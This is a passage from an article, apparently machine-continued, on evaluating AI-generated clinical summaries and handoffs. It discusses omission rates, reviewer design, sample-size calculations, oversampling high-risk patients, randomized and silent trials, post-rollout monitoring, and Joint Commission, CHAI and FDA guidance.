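The London study made the right comparison by having reviewers check both the AI summaries and the clinicians' summaries against patients' full records. A quarter of the AI summaries had a high harm score, which looks unfit for use on its own but looks like an improvement on the clinicians' 45.1%. The share of summaries that reviewers were willing to sign off with minor edits or none was also 22.2 percentage points higher for the AI. Although Yesil's title includes the word "trial", the study was a retrospective review in which nobody used the summaries to treat patients.

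Other comparisons have produced conflicting results on omissions. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the AI omitted twice as many facts as physicians did. But *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, found GPT-4 less likely than clinicians to omit important information. The result probably depends on the type of record and how much time the clinicians had. A hospital should therefore compare AI summaries with handoffs its own clinicians wrote under normal conditions.

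To make the comparison fairer, reviewers should mark a detail in a clinician's handoff as unverifiable, rather than false, if it isn't in the record. Where clinicians normally talk during handoffs, reviewers also need a recording of the conversation along with the written note. Otherwise, they would count a fact that the outgoing nurse only said aloud as an omission.

### Test the draft before and after review

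Reviewers should check the unedited AI draft and then the version that a clinician has corrected. Errors in the draft show how well the model works, and any in the corrected version could reach the next team. The difference between the two shows how much the clinician caught. NYU Langone's study of edited hospital courses does not include this figure.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University study, tested the finished work of clinicians who used an AI tool. The tool, Scout, searches a patient's record and writes answers with links to their sources. Twenty physicians, nurses and other staff completed 10 cases each, five with Scout and five without, and had to verify Scout's answers. The average time was 9.67 minutes without Scout and 6.03 minutes with it.

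A senior physician who had written the cases and knew the patients' charts gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Because the physician already knew what each answer should contain, they were well prepared to spot omissions. The researchers removed names and put every answer into the same template to hide who had used Scout.

Gao and colleagues decided in advance that Scout would pass if they could rule out an average loss of more than half a point on each of three qualities. It passed on all three. But a limit on the average loss can allow rare, severe errors. If one answer in 20 fell from 8 to 0 because of a dangerous omission and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.4 points, and with enough cases the tool would still pass. Evaluators should therefore set a separate limit for severe errors.

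GPT-4.1 checked Scout's own output by breaking it into claims and looking for each one in the chart. This method can't find omissions. When people checked every claim for five patients, the chart supported most of the claims that GPT-4.1 had flagged as errors.

A test of clinician review should resemble a normal shift, with the usual time limit and no warning that the draft contains errors. In a simulation, evaluators can remove an essential fact from some drafts and count how often clinicians restore it. They should also measure how much effort it takes to review and correct the drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%. The researchers couldn't show that the tool reduced mental workload, which they attributed partly to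 those problems.

### Test the clinician who receives the handoff

A complete summary can still fail if the reader doesn't take in the important facts. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a 2024 JAMA essay, Goodman and colleagues argued that two accurate summaries of the same record can lead doctors to different decisions because they emphasize different things. One summary of the man's record might open with "pneumonia, improving on antibiotics" and mention the heart scan at the end. Another might open with "breathlessness, possible heart failure". Both could be true, but the second would probably make a doctor look for the scan result sooner.

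Evaluators can give incoming clinicians either an AI or a human handoff for patients they don't know, with the usual amount of time to read it. The clinicians then put the handoff away and say what could go wrong with the patient tonight and what still needs doing. Evaluators compare the clinicians' answers with the must-carry list.

Next, the clinician writes the man's drug orders as if it were Thursday evening, which includes deciding whether to restart apixaban. They should have access to the chart, as they would on the ward, because some will look up what the summary left out. Recording whether each fact was in the summary, in the clinician's answer and in their orders shows where it got lost.

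*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* came close to this design. Eight physicians at two Boston hospitals answered questions about eight patients with heart failure, using either the chart alone or the chart with an AI summary. The researchers had developed the prompt on different patients. But answering questions with the chart open is easier than remembering a handoff, and eight physicians are too few to reveal rare mistakes.

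### How many summaries are enough?

Finding no life-threatening errors in 50 summaries is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3 ÷ n**

| Summaries checked, with no life-threatening errors | Highest plausible rate |
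|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To rule out a life-threatening error rate of 1% or higher, reviewers need to check about 300 summaries and find no such errors. If they find one, they need to check about 475 in total and find no others. Even a 1% rate could be far too high for a large hospital chain. Across HCA's 60,000 nurse handoffs a day, it would mean 600 life-threatening errors daily.

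The formula assumes that reviewers find every error, but clinicians searching for omissions without assistance found only half of them in the study of CARE. At that detection rate, finding no errors in 300 summaries rules out error rates above about 2%, not 1%. A must-carry list should help because reviewers know what to look for.

It also assumes that the summaries are independent. Ten summaries of one patient's record may all omit the same fact, so they provide less information than summaries of ten different patients. The Geneva test of criticality analysis, for instance, included four patients, which is far too few to estimate how often severe errors happen.

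Comparing two error rates takes even more summaries. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately:

**n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

If clinicians omit a must-carry fact from 10% of their handoffs and AI omits one from 5%, evaluators need about 430 handoffs of each kind to detect the difference. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, they need nearly 4,700 of each. Comparing both versions for the same patients can reduce these numbers, because a difficult record tends to cause problems for both.

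### Patients whom random samples miss

A random sample contains mostly ordinary patients. In the London study, the median patient was 46 years old and stayed three days, so the study provides little evidence about an 80-year-old who spends six weeks in hospital. If one patient in 200 is waiting for a biopsy result at discharge, a random sample of 300 will contain one or two such patients on average, and has a 22% chance of containing none.

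Evaluators can oversample patients for whom an omission would be most dangerous, such as those with a paused drug, a severe allergy, a pending result, a "do not resuscitate" order or a very long record. Searching orders and drug lists will find many of these patients. But some of these facts appear only in the free text of a note, so clinicians should also nominate cases.

The overall rate then needs correcting, because the sample no longer resembles the hospital. Suppose 5% of patients have a paused drug. Evaluators test 100 of them and find severe omissions in 8 summaries, then test 200 other patients and find severe omissions in 2. The raw rate is 10 out of 300, or 3.3%. Weighting each group by its share of the hospital's patients gives:

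**0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%**

Both the overall rate of 1.35% and the 8% rate for patients with a paused drug belong in the report, because a hospital might accept the overall rate but turn the tool off for those patients until the developer fixes the problem.

### From a silent trial to the wards

In a silent trial, the software writes summaries for current patients, but no clinician uses them. Evaluators compare the summaries with must-carry lists and with the handoffs clinicians gave. This can reveal problems that are not visible in old records, such as notes that arrive late or a laboratory feed that stops working.

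Some hospitals pilot summaries without testing them in a sandbox first. Lin's notes from Epic's users' meeting, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (2026), describe how Hartford assessed the risks of Epic's chart summaries and then went "straight to pilot, not in a sandbox". Hospital teams were very happy with the summaries, while use in outpatient clinics dropped quickly. A pilot is a good way to learn what clinicians like, but they can be happy with a summary without noticing what it omits.

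Stanford expanded ChatEHR in stages, starting with 15 users in January 2025. It had about 150 by the end of the pilot in June, and opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September. Gradual expansion limits the harm from an early failure, but it doesn't show whether care improved, because the early users may differ from everyone else. NYU Langone, for example, tested Epic's outpatient summaries in 2024 with 22 volunteers who had experience of digital projects. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* acknowledges that these volunteers were probably more receptive to new technology.

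Random assignment solves that problem. For handoffs, it makes sense to assign whole wards, since each handoff involves two clinicians and one summary may pass through several hands. Every ward can eventually get the tool if the hospital randomizes the start dates, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* includes a stepped-wedge trial by Afshar and colleagues, in which 66 clinicians used an AI scribe over 24 weeks. The main outcome was work exhaustion, but the researchers also scored note quality with PDSQI-9. Consultant360 reports average item scores between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5, though such averages can hide a dangerous omission.

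NYU Langone has planned a randomized trial of its hospital-course tool, which will measure note quality and time spent charting, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The trial would be much more informative about safety if it also counted how many facts that the summaries must include are missing before and after editing.

Few trials will be large enough to show a change in deaths or injuries. After a trial of AI decision support in primary care, epocrates reported that detecting modest improvements in patients' health would take more than 100,000 patients. Handoff trials can instead measure errors that lead to harm, such as missed doses, drugs that nobody restarted and test results that nobody followed up. These errors happen more often than deaths, and omissions from a summary can cause them directly.

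### The UCLA trial

In one of the few randomized trials of a chart summarizer, UCLA assigned half of 284 outpatient clinicians to use Epic's tool for 90 days in early 2026 and the other half to work as usual. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* calls them physicians, but nurse practitioners and physician assistants could also join.

The primary outcome was how demanding clinicians found it to review a chart before a visit. They rated mental demand, time pressure, physical demand and effort from 0 to 100 each, for a total out of 400. The results are in a preprint by Chin and colleagues, which Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarizes:

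| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Task load (0 to 400) | 27.4 points lower |
| Overall burnout | 0.20 points lower |
| Time per charting encounter | 1.2 seconds shorter |
| Summaries that clinicians interacted with | 14.2% of 74,474 |
| Interaction rate, first month and third month | 21.5% and 10.5% |
| Clinicians who used the tool, first month and third month | 88.7% and 66.2% |
| Users with concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations | 57.1% |

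"Reject" is too strong, since two thirds of the clinicians still used the tool in the third month. But the benefit is uncertain because the clinicians knew whether they had the tool, which could have influenced their ratings of their own workload.

The bigger gap is in safety, because the outcomes in UCLA's description cover workload, time, burnout, usability, satisfaction, productivity and patients' experience, but not errors. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the tool could summarize at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters (about 4,000 words), so it must have left out much of the information in long charts. Clinicians may have found their work less demanding because the summaries were good, or because they stopped looking for facts that the summaries omitted. Checking a sample of the 74,474 summaries against patients' records would help distinguish these explanations.

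### Monitoring after the rollout

Hospitals can't rely on clinicians to report problems. At a European university hospital, 28 physicians tested an AI assistant for a month before more than 1,000 staff began using it, and feedback declined after the test (Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice* reports that even in a two-month pilot at Stanford, clinicians commented on only 124 of 783 summaries.

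For ChatEHR's fixed tasks, Shah and colleagues keep a set of patient records with answers that clinicians have checked, and rerun the tasks on these records whenever the underlying model changes. They also re-extract some of the records to check whether any data have stopped arriving. For summaries that clinicians request in the chat window, they estimate 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, but they don't estimate omissions.

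A hospital could fill this gap by auditing 25 summaries a month, using must-carry lists and oversampling high-risk patients. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the audit will cover only 75 summaries from each version, and finding no severe errors in 75 rules out only rates above about 4%. So the hospital also needs a larger fixed test that it can rerun with each new version.

### What regulators and accreditors ask for

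The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on AI in September 2025. *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists its seven elements: governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, notes that the guidance is not binding.

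None of the seven elements deals specifically with omissions. The Joint Commission and CHAI call the guidance an "initial, high-level document", and Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that later playbooks will supply the details. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance, according to 24x7. The most useful recommendation for handoffs is to test AI tools on local data. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary of the guidance in JAMA, includes this recommendation.

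NHS England advises obtaining omission rates from suppliers of AI scribes. A hospital should also ask how severe the omissions were and how many summaries the supplier checked.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Links to the record can help clinicians do this, but not for facts that the software leaves out. A summarizer may not count as decision support. The registry entry for the UCLA trial describes Epic's tool as providing a summary and no decision support.

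### Is this too much work?

A full evaluation takes a lot of clinician time. If two clinicians each spend half an hour per patient, 300 patients take 300 clinician-hours. Repeating that for four model updates a year would take 1,200 hours, which few hospitals could spare. A small hospital would probably skip the evaluation.

Reading records and choosing facts takes most of the effort, but a hospital has to do this only once for each patient in a fixed test. For each new version of the model, reviewers only need to check its summaries for the listed facts and for false statements. Software can do much of the checking for listed facts by looking for one at a time. Clinicians can then review the facts it marks as missing and a sample of those it marks as present.

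Hospitals could also run the large test as a group or have a supplier run it, with an outside team choosing the must-carry facts. The test cases should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise adjust their prompts to suit those cases, and the team should regularly add new cases.

Each hospital would still need a small local test, because its notes, data feeds and patients differ from those of other hospitals. A test of 50 summaries would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one instance of an error that affects 6% of summaries, such as one caused by a missing pharmacy feed. For an error that affects 1%, the chance is only 39%, so the local test can't replace the shared one.

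Automated detectors can help with monitoring. At OmitEHR's reported cost, a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month could check every summary for $30 to $130 a month. Clinicians would review the most serious warnings, plus some summaries without warnings to find out what the detector misses.
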